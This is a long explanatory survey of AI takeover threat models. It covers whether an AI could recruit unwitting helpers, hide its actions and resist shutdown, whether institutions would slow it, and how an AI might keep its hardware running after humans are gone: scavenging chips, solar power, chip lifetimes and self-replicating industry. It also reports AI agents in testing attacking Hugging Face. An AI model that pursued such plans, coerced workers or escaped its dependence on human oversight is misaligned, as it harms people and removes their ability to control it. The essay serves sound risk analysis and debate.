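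An AI would therefore do much better with helpers who did not know what their work was for, as in Yudkowsky's scenarios. Their ignorance would limit what it could ask of them. Many people would accept a job setting up servers for an unfamiliar company, but few would believe an innocent explanation for an order to seize a television station.

A takeover would also require abilities other than persuasion. According to Axios, the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control. To do so, they would have to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown.

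### Whether institutions would hold

Some critics doubt that even a brilliant AI would gain much power. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades while people remained in charge. They consider "superintelligence", as usually described, incoherent.

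In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, Narayanan and Kapoor split intelligence into capability and power. By power they mean the ability to change one's surroundings, which people owe largely to their tools. This resembles Jebari and Lundborg's distinction between intelligence and "techne", but Narayanan and Kapoor draw a more hopeful conclusion. They expect people and organisations to use AI to increase their own power, and they expect more and more jobs to consist of supervising AI.

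They also expect the change to be slow enough for people to adapt. Nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had done little for productivity, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their workers. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself, while self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because safety limited how much they could learn by trial and error on the road.

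When AI can do serious harm, regulators and customers often slow its adoption further. A widely sold tool for detecting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. After automated trading contributed to a sudden stock market crash in 2010, regulators introduced curbs such as automatic trading pauses. Narayanan and Kapoor think such limits would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast, because AI's benefits and dangers both come mainly from putting it to use.

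This is a serious problem for *Stuxnet, not Skynet*, in which the world automates its economy and armies within a few years, but less of a problem for scenarios in which AIs gain power slowly. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* assumes that people adopt AI willingly, which they could do over decades. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* makes the related objection that even if the effects of AI arrive gradually at first, they need not resemble the effects of earlier technologies. For example, AI can advise a factory owner on how to run the business, which the electric motors of 1910 could not do.

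Narayanan himself expects something like that to happen with AI. *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?* cites an interview in which he describes future chief executives who could leave most or all of their big decisions to AI. These executives would still have the authority to ignore the AI's advice, as Narayanan could point out, but any who ignored good advice would lose business to those who followed it. After years of following it, executives might no longer be able to tell good advice from bad.

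The writer Derek Thompson calls the essay one of the wisest he has read about AI, then asks what would happen if it were wrong. He describes the opposing view, that AI will set off an intelligence explosion by writing its own code. In Narayanan and Kapoor's account, however, even a very capable new AI would have to wait for people to put it to use.

That answer works for an AI that waits for permission. Hospitals and banks adopt new technology slowly because they obey regulators and fear lawsuits, neither of which would restrain an AI that broke into their computers. The Hugging Face attack came from agents that OpenAI was still testing, so an AI can do damage before it goes on sale. OpenAI eventually stopped the tests, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that people stay in charge, but its slow response is less encouraging.

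### Dangerous knowledge in human hands

In *ASI existential risk* (2025), the physicist Michael Nielsen thinks that debating whether an AI would rebel distracts people from a simpler danger. Superintelligence would give enormous power to its users, who could cause a catastrophe with an AI that did exactly as it was told.

He begins by observing that a deep understanding of nature is useful for good and bad purposes alike. Quantum mechanics led to modern electronics and much of modern medicine, and also to nuclear weapons. He then asks whether there might be a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and simple technology that could end humanity or kill, say, more than 90% of it. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is the idea that such technologies exist. Nobody knows of one yet. If one exists, a superintelligence might find it centuries sooner than people would, and could explain it to someone with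 little training.

Safeguards on a particular AI would not solve this problem. Armies and intelligence agencies would want versions without them. Nielsen also cites work by the biologist Kevin Esvelt in which removing the safeguards from a published model cost a few hundred dollars. The people who control an AI also disagree about what it should refuse to do. So even if every developer worked out how to make its AI obedient, some of those AIs would obey dangerous people.

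In Nielsen's argument, the AI's user has the hands and factories that the AI lacks, and the AI would not have to hide, recruit anyone or want anything. Kruel's claim that an AI would be stuck without nanotechnology therefore does not rebut the argument.

Nielsen's main example of a dangerous user is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that tried to bring about the apocalypse in the 1990s. It had more than 10,000 members, some with scientific training, and made chemical weapons in quantities that were in theory enough to kill millions, but its attacks killed only dozens. Nielsen concludes that many groups with such aims have lacked competence, which AI could supply. A sceptic could respond that even with scientists, money and the weapon itself, the cult could not cause deaths on the scale it wanted. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues did not settle how much an AI's advice would help, and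 it used models that were far from superintelligent.

Nielsen thinks the best objection is that societies have usually dealt with new dangers as they appeared. They screen orders, police laboratories and sign treaties, such as the one that protected the ozone layer, and they would have AI to help. He expects this to work in the short term but to fail later if dangerous discoveries arrive faster than governments can respond. Even experts can misjudge such discoveries, as Admiral William Leahy did when he told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off.

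In a postscript, Nielsen considers how people in 5000 BCE would have reacted if told that each of their descendants would have a thousand times their destructive power. They would probably have expected disaster, but their descendants developed laws, courts and democracy. He thinks it would be foolish to assume that governments will improve quickly enough this time, though he does not claim to know that they won't.

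His most disputed claim is that efforts to make AI obedient may have increased the danger. Training chatbots on human ratings made them more polite and helped ChatGPT succeed, which drew money into the race to build more powerful systems. Some readers took him to mean that nobody should try to control AI. He replied that control might well help, but that controlling an AI is different from being safe from what people do with it. He recommends strengthening governance and defences outside the AI companies, but says he does not know whether this would be enough.

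Here he agrees with people who are much less worried about AI. Vermeer recommends fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on the most powerful greenhouse gases and better monitoring for pandemics, and Narayanan and Kapoor want societies to become more resilient in general. These measures would help against an attack by an AI, a cult or a government, but they would do much less to protect a country whose leaders had already handed their decisions to an AI.

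## Keeping and replacing its hardware without human workers

RAND's team listed survival without human maintainers as one of four things an AI would need to cause extinction. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) defines this ability more exactly, calling a population of AIs self-sufficient if it could keep copying itself indefinitely after all humans suddenly died, using whatever chips, robots and factories it had by then. Intelligence alone would not be enough, because an AI might know how to repair a power station and still fail if people had never put any robots there.

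### Whether killing everyone would be suicide

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky imagines everyone on Earth falling over dead within the same second. A 2023 post by Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts, *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* ("TAI" stands for transformative AI), considers what would happen to the AI afterwards. Heninger concludes that, in a world like today's, the AI would probably not survive either.

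Without human workers, a superintelligence would need another way to run the power grid and replace broken parts. Its chips would also wear out, after five to seven years by Heninger's estimate. Only a few companies can do each step of making new ones, and much of what their engineers know isn't written down.

One of the four objections Heninger answers is that the AI could work out how to do everything itself. He accepts that it might, but it could not be sure without trying, so it would be staking its future on untested skills. Robots with hands as good as a person's would reduce the risk, but most people have such hands and still could not make a chip without long training.

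Heninger thinks people would notice if the AI practised beforehand. They may struggle to tell whether an AI is lying about its aims, but they could easily see that it was running a chip factory or a power grid. He also warns that people might give an AI this practice themselves, for example by telling it to design self-copying space probes.

The AI might instead force or persuade skilled workers to help until it had learned their jobs. Heninger replies that it would need cooperation from a great many people in different countries, which is harder than winning over a small group of its choosing. Finally, the AI might not care whether it survived. But the usual reason to expect an AI to kill everyone is that it would want to remove threats to its long-term goals, and it would normally need to survive to pursue those goals.

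His reply about rehearsal is the weakest, because the rehearsal doesn't need to be secret. Cotra expects AI developers, chip factories and their suppliers to race to automate their own work as soon as AIs can do it. Inspectors could then watch an AI learn every job in the industry and mistake it for ordinary cost-cutting.

One reader complained to AI Impacts that the post overlooks obvious partial solutions because it never considers the problem from the AI's point of view. Another argued that an AI able to kill everyone at once would have made itself independent first. Both comments apply to an AI that plans well. A third reader worried about an AI that plans poorly, which might wreck civilisation while imitating a fictional villain and then find that nobody is left to maintain it. If Heninger is right, a far-sighted AI has a reason to wait, but that reason would not stop a careless one.

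### Scavenging in an empty world

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, thinks an AI could survive with very little equipment. In an online exchange, he imagined that everyone had died and left behind an AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann. It runs on one chip connected to a solar panel and controls two robots remotely. The robots collect more chips and solar panels to run more copies of the AI, and they build more robots from salvaged parts. Elsewhere he has suggested that one robot might be enough to start.

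Byrnes pointed out that solar panels can work for 30 years, and he thought chips could last for decades if the AI kept them cool and free of dust. Students had already built fingerless, remote-controlled robots for about $20,000 that could vacuum, make coffee and cook a meal. The AI might take a very long time to learn to make new chips, but it would have no deadline.

His critic replied that robots and chips depend on modern industry and would stop working within weeks or months. The critic expected power grids to collapse within days, leaving the AI without electricity to build anything. He thought such an AI would need at least 300 to 3,000 years before it could keep producing robots, because it would have little computing power and people had already used up the most accessible resources.

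Byrnes replied that he had included solar panels so the AI would not need a grid. The critic had missed this, and agreed that an AI with its own solar power could slowly and painfully rebuild supply chains. The claim about weeks or months is therefore plausible for a data centre that relies on the grid, but not for every AI.

Besides a working panel, Byrnes's scenario requires an AI that is capable enough while running on chips its robots can find and power. The robots must build their replacements faster than they wear out, and the existing chips must last until the AI can make new ones. A sceptic has to identify something essential that would fail before the AI could repair it, replace it or manage without it. Pointing to the complexity of today's industry is not enough, because it serves eight billion people and a small group of machines would need far less.

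An H100 running continuously would need about ten rooftop solar panels and some batteries, not the single panel that "a chip and a panel" suggests. The chip uses up to 700 watts, while a 400-watt panel produces perhaps 70 watts on average over day and night. A trillion-weight model on 16 H100s would need about 20 kilowatts, including the rest of its servers, or nearly 300 panels. Robots could find that many at a solar farm. Many home systems also shut down when the grid does, though a competent electrician could rewire them.

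Byrnes expects future AI to need no more than about one chip per human-level mind. If controlling each robot took thousands of chips, the robots might run out of usable chips before they could make more.

Starting with only two robots would also be risky. Suppose each has a 5% chance of breaking down in any week, and the other can repair it by the next. Both would break down in the same week about once every 400 weeks, which gives a 12% chance of losing both within a year. With ten robots, the chance of losing all of them in the same week is negligible, unless a storm or a shared design fault disables them together. Another sceptic suspected that each generation of salvaged robots would be clumsier and less reliable than the one before. Nobody has tested this, but if true, it would matter more than the number of robots at the start.

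### How an advanced chip is made

Making new chips would be much harder than collecting old ones. The table shows the main stages for an AI processor and its memory.

| Stage | What happens | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon | Furnaces and chemical plants turn quartz into extremely pure silicon | A small group of specialist producers |
| Wafers | Manufacturers melt the silicon in quartz crucibles, grow a single crystal and saw it into discs 30 centimetres across | Five companies make most of them; much of the crucible quartz comes from one district in North Carolina |
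| Patterning | A machine prints the finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet light | Only ASML in the Netherlands makes these machines, with mirrors from Zeiss in Germany |
| Building the layers | Other machines etch the pattern, add materials and impurities, and polish the surface, again and again | TSMC in Taiwan makes most advanced AI chips; Samsung and Intel are its closest rivals |
| Memory | Manufacturers make memory chips and stack them | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron |
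| Packaging | A factory joins the processor and memory on a shared base | Mostly TSMC |

A wafer goes through hundreds of steps over about three months, and a speck of dust can ruin a chip. One of ASML's most advanced chipmaking machines has more than 100,000 parts. To keep the chip industry going, an AI would therefore have to replace the factories that make the machines as well as the ones that make the chips.

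Building a chip factory takes years even when every supplier is available. TSMC began building its first Arizona factory in 2021 and started mass production in late 2024, using a process it already ran in Taiwan. In 2023 the company announced a delay, which it blamed on a shortage of experienced workers, and sent technicians from Taiwan to help.

That shortage involves the kind of unwritten skill Heninger had in mind. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate with Cotra, the journalist Timothy B. Lee imagines that everyone in the chip industry vanishes, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because the thousands of people who knew which settings a particular machine needs, and what goes wrong without those settings, would be gone.

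Cotra replies that companies have a financial reason to train AIs on exactly these tasks, so the AIs might already know them when the people disappear. She adds that if they don't, they might learn well enough to start out doing the work badly and improve by trial and error. Lee admits that he does not know the industry well, and his thought experiment is about humans, not AIs. But it does show why the timing of the disappearance matters, because an AI that had already run a chip factory for a year would have much less to learn than one that entered an abandoned factory with a manual.

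People who plan self-expanding industry in space have also treated chips as especially hard to make. Centauri Dreams (2017), a website about interstellar travel, published a staged plan in which robots learn to make metals, solar cells and then plastics. At a late stage, they assemble their own circuit boards but still import the chips.

Byrnes thinks an AI could use a much simpler chip industry, since today's is designed to keep costs low at enormous scale. His example is electron-beam lithography, which draws patterns with a beam of electrons instead of printing them with light. It can draw finer lines than ASML's machines with far simpler equipment, but it is extremely slow. A 10-nanoamp beam exposing half a wafer at 100 microcoulombs per square centimetre would take about 41 days to draw one layer. An ASML machine can print about 200 wafers an hour, so matching one would take roughly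 200,000 of the simpler machines.

An AI alone in the world would not need to match it. If each chip had 60 layers, a thousand electron-beam machines could pattern about 150 wafers a year, enough for about 9,000 large chips, including faulty ones. That output would support a small population of AIs, but making the chips would also require pure silicon, special gases, vacuum pumps and etching equipment.

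It could also use cruder chips. The Chinese company SMIC has made fairly advanced ones without extreme ultraviolet machines. Much cruder chips would be far less powerful for their size, because making every feature ten times as wide cuts the number of transistors in a given area to about a hundredth.

### How long the existing chips would last

How soon the AI had to make new chips would depend on how quickly the old ones failed. Published lifetimes range from one year to more than eight, partly because some describe how long a chip keeps its commercial value, not how long it works. Tully (2026), in *The hidden menace behind Big Tech’s AI arms race*, reports an investment manager's view that AI hardware is worthless in as little as three years. A chip that has lost its commercial value because competitors have better ones can still work perfectly well, and an AI with no competitors would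 have little reason to throw it away.

The lowest physical estimate has weak support. Tom's Hardware's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* gives one to three years under heavy use, but the figure comes from an unnamed Google specialist whose identity the site could not verify. (A GPU is the type of processor that runs most AI.)

Better data come from Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019 with 18,688 GPUs. According to *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation that uses these data, Titan's GPUs lasted about 2.8 years on average, though replacements installed in 2017 were significantly more reliable. *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2023) modelled failures among more than 30,000 GPUs used in Titan, because earlier work had suggested that a GPU's position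 in the machine affected how long it lasted. An AI could move its chips to better positions more easily than it could correct a manufacturing fault.

Newer chips seem to last longer. *The big wrinkle in the multitrillion-dollar AI buildout* (2025) quotes Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, saying that GPUs the company shipped six years earlier are still fully in use. The software engineer Sean Goedecke collects similar claims in a 2026 review. Google says it runs eight-year-old AI chips at full capacity, and the head of Amazon's cloud business says it has never retired a server with A100s, which Nvidia introduced in 2020. These companies benefit from convincing investors that chips last, and it is hard to infer from surviving chips how many others failed. Goedecke also found an anonymous report of a university cluster that lost fewer than 20% of its GPUs in six years.

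Other studies count errors, many of which a restart can fix. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, 2025) analysed two and a half years of errors and projected that a large system would need 5% to 20% spare capacity to cope with them. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s for 54 days, faults in GPUs or their memory interrupted the work 220 times, a rate of about 9 faults per 100 chips a year. If every fault had been permanent, the average chip would have lasted 11 years.

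Estimating how long a stock of chips would last from their average life requires an assumption about when they fail. The estimate here assumes that a working chip is equally likely to fail in any year, however old it is. If the average life is *τ* years, the share still working after *t* years is e^(−*t*/*τ*). With Heninger's figure of about six years for the average life, 37% would remain after six years and about 4% after twenty. The table applies the formula to 20 million chips, roughly the number of H100-equivalents that manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025.

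| Average life | Basis | Left after 6 years | Left after 20 years | Number left after 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 years | Titan | 12% | 0.08% | about 12 |
| 6 years | Heninger's estimate | 37% | 4% | 25,000 |
| 11 years | Llama 3, if every fault was permanent | 58% | 16% | 530,000 |
| 27 years | University cluster, at 20% lost in six years | 80% | 48% | 4.5 million |

Real chips do not fail at a constant rate. Some are faulty from the start. *GPU Useful Life*, an unsigned compilation, cites an analyst's claim that 15% of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs are returned for repair or replacement. The remaining chips fail less often until they begin to wear out, so the formula probably overestimates how many very old chips still work. It also assumes that the robots reach the data centres before fire or damp damages them.

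Keeping spare chips in storage would let the AI run for much longer. If it ran all 20 million chips and they lasted six years on average, only about a million would still work after 18 years. If it ran one million and stored the rest, it would use about 167,000 spares a year, and they would last about 114 years if stored chips did not decay. Running chips more gently would also make them last longer. By a common rule of thumb, many kinds of heat damage take twice as long when a part runs 10 °C cooler. But a chip that ran only when the sun was out would heat up and cool down every day, which strains its solder joints.

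The AI could also fall back on weaker chips in homes and offices. Fortune (2025) notes that even the graphics chips in games consoles could run AI, and cites research suggesting that a scattered network would be slower than a data centre but might cope better with failures. The AI might have to run a smaller, less capable version of itself on these chips.

Electronics also decay in storage. Centauri Dreams' *A Metallurgist’s Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes* (2026) lists ways this happens, including ageing solder and tiny metal whiskers that can grow across a circuit. Engineers have almost no data on machines older than about 50 years, and repair equipment ages too. The essay is about spacecraft that travel for tens of thousands of years, so its objections apply less to an AI that needs to last for decades.

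Chips are therefore probably not the AI's most urgent problem. Even if they last six years on average, careful rationing could keep some running for decades. Batteries often wear out within 15 years, and a robot's joints could fail much sooner. Heninger's argument is stronger when it rests on electricity and repairs than when it rests on chip lifetimes.

### Computers made of something else

An AI could avoid the chip industry if it could run on another kind of hardware. In *Nanosystems*, Drexler proposed a mechanical computer made of diamondoid rods. Knobs on each rod either block another rod or let it slide past, forming a lock that works as a switch, like a transistor. He calculated that a processor with a million of these locks would fit in a cube 400 nanometres across and carry out about 10^16 instructions per second per watt.

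An H100 performs about 2.8 × 10^12 operations per second per watt, so Drexler's figure is about 3,500 times higher. The comparison is rough, since an instruction and one of the H100's simple operations are different amounts of work. A machine this efficient would need far less solar power. But nobody has built one of the rods, and building Drexler's computer would require molecular manufacturing, which this AI is assumed not to have.

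The human brain proves that a powerful computer need not come from a chip factory. It uses about 20 watts and grows from food, water and oxygen. Byrnes suggests that an AI might grow brain-like computers in vats, with robots to look after them.

The brain does not prove that an AI could move to such a computer. A brain learns over many years by changing its own connections. A chip can load an AI's weights within minutes, but nobody knows how to copy a large AI into living cells. In 2022 the Australian company Cortical Labs reported that a dish of about 800,000 neurons had improved at the video game *Pong*, but a human brain has about 100,000 times as many. The company now sells a computer that keeps neurons alive for up to six months, but someone has to supply sterile nutrients, and the device still needs ordinary chips to communicate with the cells.

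An AI might eventually develop either substrate, but it would need working chips while it did so. If it had just killed its technicians, neither would be ready in time to replace those chips.

### Keeping the workers

Forecasts of self-sufficiency mostly assume that people automate the economy before they disappear. Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population is more likely than not within ten years. She mainly expects robots to do the work, but says that superintelligent systems might instead develop small biological machines that copy themselves. Lee thinks there is less than a 10% chance of self-sufficiency within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens. He has watched delivery robots and self-driving cars spread much more slowly than their early success suggested.

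*The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (Yamakawa, 2024) lists 21 technologies that an AI would need and concludes that developing them without human help could take more than a century. This is weak evidence, because Yamakawa got the difficulty ratings by asking chatbots. In one of the five runs, the chatbot reversed the usual pattern and rated most technologies easier to achieve without people. Yamakawa also warns against trusting the predictions too much.

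The AI could survive even if its industries were inefficient. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra defines "adequacy" as the point at which machines can produce anything at all in an industry without people. Output might fall by 99%, which would ruin a company but might be enough for an AI running on stored chips. The AI would need to reach this point in every industry it depended on.

Until then, an AI that wanted to survive would be safest keeping people alive. Cotra guesses that today's AIs depend on tens of millions of workers, and Lee agrees. The work is also spread around the world. Lee points out that if the AI needs a material from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine to do whatever the machines cannot.

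These workers would not need to understand the whole system. Cotra and Lee discuss a society in which people wear cameras and earpieces and an AI tells them exactly what to do. Lee thinks this could become technically possible a decade or more before robots could replace everyone, though he doubts that people would put up with it. Cotra worries that if the number of essential workers fell to a few thousand, an AI might find enough volunteers, or threaten enough people, to manage without everyone else's consent.

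An AI that aims to outlive humanity therefore has to become self-sufficient first, but Cotra thinks an AI that aims to rule might keep firm control of the world while people still did essential physical work.

If an AI depended on human workers to maintain its hardware, they would have some power over it. Yamakawa suggests that humanity could delay self-sufficient AI to keep this advantage, though he adds that an AI intent on surviving might resist. A strike would also hurt the workers. Technicians who shut down a power grid to stop an AI would cut off electricity to hospitals, water pumps and their own homes, so many of them might keep the grid running even if the AI didn't threaten them.

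## Building an industrial base with ordinary robots

An AI would stop needing technicians once machines could do all their work, including making more machines. Robots, excavators and steel mills much like today's would be enough if together they could make everything they were made of. They would multiply far more slowly than Drexler's molecular assemblers were meant to, and people could see it happening.

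### How factories can copy themselves

Szabo (1994), in *Nanotechnology, Self-Reproduction & Agile Manufacturing*, credits the mathematician John von Neumann with first proposing self-replicating machines. To copy itself, a machine that builds things from a plan seems to need a plan of itself, which must include a plan of the plan, and so on forever. Von Neumann solved this problem in the late 1940s by using one set of instructions twice. The machine follows the instructions to build a second machine, then copies them into the new machine without interpreting them. Cells also use their DNA in both ways.

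For an AI running an industry, making parts is harder than supplying instructions, because instructions are files. An industry has *closure* if it can make every kind of part it contains. For example, a lathe cannot smelt the copper for its own motor, but a smelter can, and the lathe can make shafts for the smelter's pumps.

In the summer of 1980, a NASA study group tried to design an industry like this for the Moon. Its report, *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), describes a 100-ton "seed" factory that would use local materials and established industrial techniques to make a complete copy of itself in a year. To prove closure, engineers would have to list every screw, washer and spring in the factory and show that it could make them all in the right numbers within that year. The group argued that closure was plausible but did not compile the list.

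A factory that can make almost all of its own parts might satisfy a company but would still leave an AI dependent on people. Suppose the lunar factory could make 96% of its own mass and had to import the rest. Its first copy would need 4 tons of imports. After ten yearly doublings, the factories would weigh about 100,000 tons. The next doubling would need about 4,000 tons of imports, and whoever supplied them could stop the growth at any time.

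The group wanted NASA to have the factory running early in the twenty-first century, but NASA never built it. The idea doesn't depend on the Moon or on nanotechnology. In *Social Implications of Nanotech*, a 2003 mailing-list message, Hanson considered a local plant that could copy itself within a year. He warned that the first company or military power to develop one could gain a large and sudden cost advantage.

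### Three stages of an industrial explosion

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, discusses what might happen if robot factories built more and better robot factories. Davidson and Hadshar expect this "industrial explosion" to begin later and go more slowly than an intelligence explosion, since building a factory takes longer than training an AI. They divide the industrial explosion into three stages.

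In the first, AIs direct human workers, as in the society Cotra and Lee discussed. Davidson and Hadshar guess that workers would become about twice as productive and organisations three times as productive, and that twice as many people would do manual work. Together these changes would raise physical output about tenfold. The gain would happen only once, because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work.

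In the second stage, robots and other machines replace the workers, so production can grow without more people. The third stage is nanotechnology. Davidson and Hadshar expect engineers to make ever smaller machines because small things are quicker to build. They estimate the maximum speed of growth from animal populations. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days, and rats in about six weeks. In this account, molecular machines arrive at the end of an industrial explosion, whereas in Yudkowsky's 2006 scenario they take the place of one.

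Davidson and Hadshar estimated the starting speed of the second stage in two ways. The first compares what factories produce with what they are worth. In 2022 American manufacturers used about $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment to add about $2.6 trillion of value. If all of that value had been new buildings and equipment, the stock would have doubled in about 2.1 years (5.4 ÷ 2.6). They think superhuman management could make this two to four times faster, which would cut the doubling time to about a year or less.

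The second estimate is based on how soon a robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night and was twice as good as the average worker might do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000 to make, it would earn that back in five months. But a robot population growing that fast would need new factories within weeks, and hurried construction is expensive, so Davidson and Hadshar lengthened the doubling time to between one and two years. They then shortened it to about a year because AI would also do the design and management that people do now.

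The agreement between the two methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because each arrives at a year only after a generous guess about what AI would contribute. Forethought calls the work a rough research note, and the appendix's final estimate for the first real-world doublings is "a few years".

Growth could also speed up, because industries usually learn to make a product more cheaply as they make more of it. Based on the record of other industries, Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before the growth rate doubles. If the growth rate doubled with every three doublings in the number of robots, each of those doublings would take about 79% as long as the one before.

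### Reading a growth rate from an input-output table

Hanson's blog post *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* makes a bolder claim. He writes that factories can already double physical capital in a few weeks to a few months, but the economy grows more slowly because nobody can manufacture workers. He thinks the economy might double every month or so with artificial workers. The manufacturing figures above suggest a doubling time of about two years, so Hanson's rate may fit a few very productive factories but not the whole chain of mines, mills and power stations that supply them.

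Governments measure that chain with input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other. The row for steel, for example, shows how much steel carmakers use. Companion tables record the machines and buildings each industry owns. According to Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), the economist Wassily Leontief, who invented the method, predicted in 1945 how much steel the United States would need in 1950 and was off by no more than a couple of percentage points.

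Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), used the American tables for 2017 to calculate how fast a fully automated economy could grow. Binder (2026), in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, first assumes that labour is free and that nobody consumes anything, so industry can reinvest all its output. In an economy with only one industry, the growth rate would be

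*g* = (1 − *a* − *d*) ÷ *b*

where *a* is the materials used up in making a dollar of output, *d* is the cost of replacing equipment that wears out meanwhile, and *b* is the equipment needed to produce a dollar of output a year. If *a* is 50 cents, *d* is 6 cents and *b* is 72 cents, the economy grows at a rate of 0.61 a year. The doubling time is 0.693 divided by the rate, or about 1.1 years.

These figures match Binder's result for factories that keep their present working hours. His own calculation covers 398 industries, so each of the three quantities becomes a large table. Von Neumann showed how to find the mix of industries that lets them all grow together at the highest possible rate.

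Binder then added costs and delays one at a time. The table gives his growth rates per year, with doubling times in brackets.

| Assumptions, added in turn | Plants staffed day and night, with normal downtime | Plants that never stop |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 0.85 (10 months) | 1.38 (6 months) |
| Robots and computers replace workers, at a cost | 0.79 (11 months) | 1.26 (7 months) |
| Mining and fuel production need twice the equipment | 0.70 (12 months) | 1.20 (7 months) |
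| New equipment is idle for a month and new buildings for six | 0.59 (14 months) | 0.95 (9 months) |
| People consume a large part of the output | 0.32 (26 months) | 0.57 (15 months) |

His main estimate, in the fourth row, is that the economy would take between nine months and 1.2 years to double if it reinvested everything and had no new technology except the AI and robots themselves.

Replacing workers with robots costs little in this model. A $30,000 robot that did $30 worth of work an hour, around the clock, would pay for itself in six weeks. Robot-making would account for only 1.4% of the fastest-growing economy's output and data centres for 0.5%, while machinery's share would rise from 1.1% to 17.1%. If robots and computing cost ten times as much, the growth rate in the first column would fall by about two-fifths, from 0.79 to 0.46. That drop seems too large to call insignificant,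 as Binder does.

Fuel is a bigger problem. Two doublings of the economy would use up most of the world's oil reserves. Switching to solar power and batteries would cut the rate from 0.79 to 0.45, and switching to nuclear power would cut it to 0.50, even before any construction delays. The table's allowance for fuel is much smaller. Binder acknowledges that an economy that gave up fossil fuels without better technology would probably take closer to two years than one to double.

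### Getting there from today's economy

These rates apply to an economy that already consists mostly of machinery, metals and construction. Today's economy produces many consumer goods and services and relatively few machine tools. In the second part of his series, Binder modelled the shift from today's economy to the machinery-heavy one while holding people's consumption at its present level.

He used electricity and other utilities to measure progress, because every industry needs energy, and power stations are expensive to build. Assuming plausible delays and rates of saving, utility output takes four or five years to double after full automation, then about two more to double again. The number of robots passes 20 million around the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth.

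In a simpler version of the model, the size of the initial investment matters little. Total production would double in about five years if investors put 13% of national income into an automated sector that reinvested all its output, and in about twelve years if they put in only 0.1%. In the United States, 0.1% of national income is roughly $30 billion a year, which a single large technology company could afford. The model assumes that the company could keep buying whatever its factories could not yet make, but its suppliers could refuse to sell to it.

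### Power stations that copy themselves in weeks

In the fourth part, Binder looked beyond present methods and asked how fast an advanced power supply could reproduce. He started from its energy payback time, which is how long a power system takes to generate as much energy as it took to build. For large solar farms this is now about a year, partly because their panels have to survive outdoors for decades.

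Binder designed a solar power system that would last only one year. Its panels are a thin plastic film, rolled out over the ground and fastened with steel staples. Iron batteries store power for the night, and lines carry it 1,000 kilometres. The system would generate the energy used to make it in about ten days. Including delays and the energy needed to build the factories, it could double in about 16 days. Across four designs and a range of transport delays, the shortest doubling times run from roughly ten days to a month.

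This long-run limit is based on energy alone, and an economy could easily grow more slowly than its power supply. When Binder made energy free in a model based on today's techniques, the maximum growth rate rose only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, because machine tools and steel became the new constraint. He thinks that advanced mining and smelting could keep up with the solar panels, but he is less sure about robots, vehicles and chips, which need longer supply chains. The solar design relies on a type of cell that nobody yet makes on a large scale and on a battery catalyst that has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests.

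Molecular machines would not escape these limits entirely. If they stored power overnight and sent it across a country, Binder expects their power supply would still take weeks to double. If they used the power where it was generated, the thickness of the panels would become the main constraint, and he cannot rule out doubling in several days. A film much thinner than his panels could in theory collect the energy needed to make it sooner, but it would leave little for other uses. Power supply would therefore soon limit the growth of a Drexler-style factory that could copy itself every hour.

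### What the growth rates take for granted

All of these figures assume that machines can already do every job in the economy. Vasco Grilo, who reposted an interview with Binder (*How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Moorhouse, 2026), objects that Binder has shown that an industrial explosion is possible but has said very little about how likely it is. The objection is correct as far as it goes, because an input-output table records how much labour a steel mill uses but contains no evidence about when a robot could do that work.

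Binder has a good reply to a weaker version of the objection, in which robots can't do a few of the tasks. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers replaced by robots in the other 19 could move to that one, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of people. That would keep an economy growing, but it would leave an AI dependent on more human workers than ever in the remaining jobs.

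Chips are another possible bottleneck, since few companies can make the most advanced ones. Replying to readers under the name djbinder, Binder doubts that chips would hold back growth for long, because they are a small share of the equipment an automated economy needs and companies could make up for slow production by building more plants. But he adds that he has not examined the question in detail, and that a shortage could be hidden inside one of his larger categories. Dollar share is also a poor measure of how hard something is to replace, and a machine may not work without a part that accounts for a thousandth of its price.

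The amount of computing needed to replace a worker is uncertain too. Binder uses an estimate of the computing needed to match a human brain, and the plausible range spans a factor of 10,000. He accepts that growth could be much slower if AI workers needed 1,000 times as much computing as he assumes, though he expects the cost to keep falling.

Leontief's steel forecast gives some reason to trust input-output tables, but it covered only five years of fairly ordinary growth. Nobody has tested such a table on an economy that grows more than twenty times as fast as the one the government surveyed.

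### The robots of today

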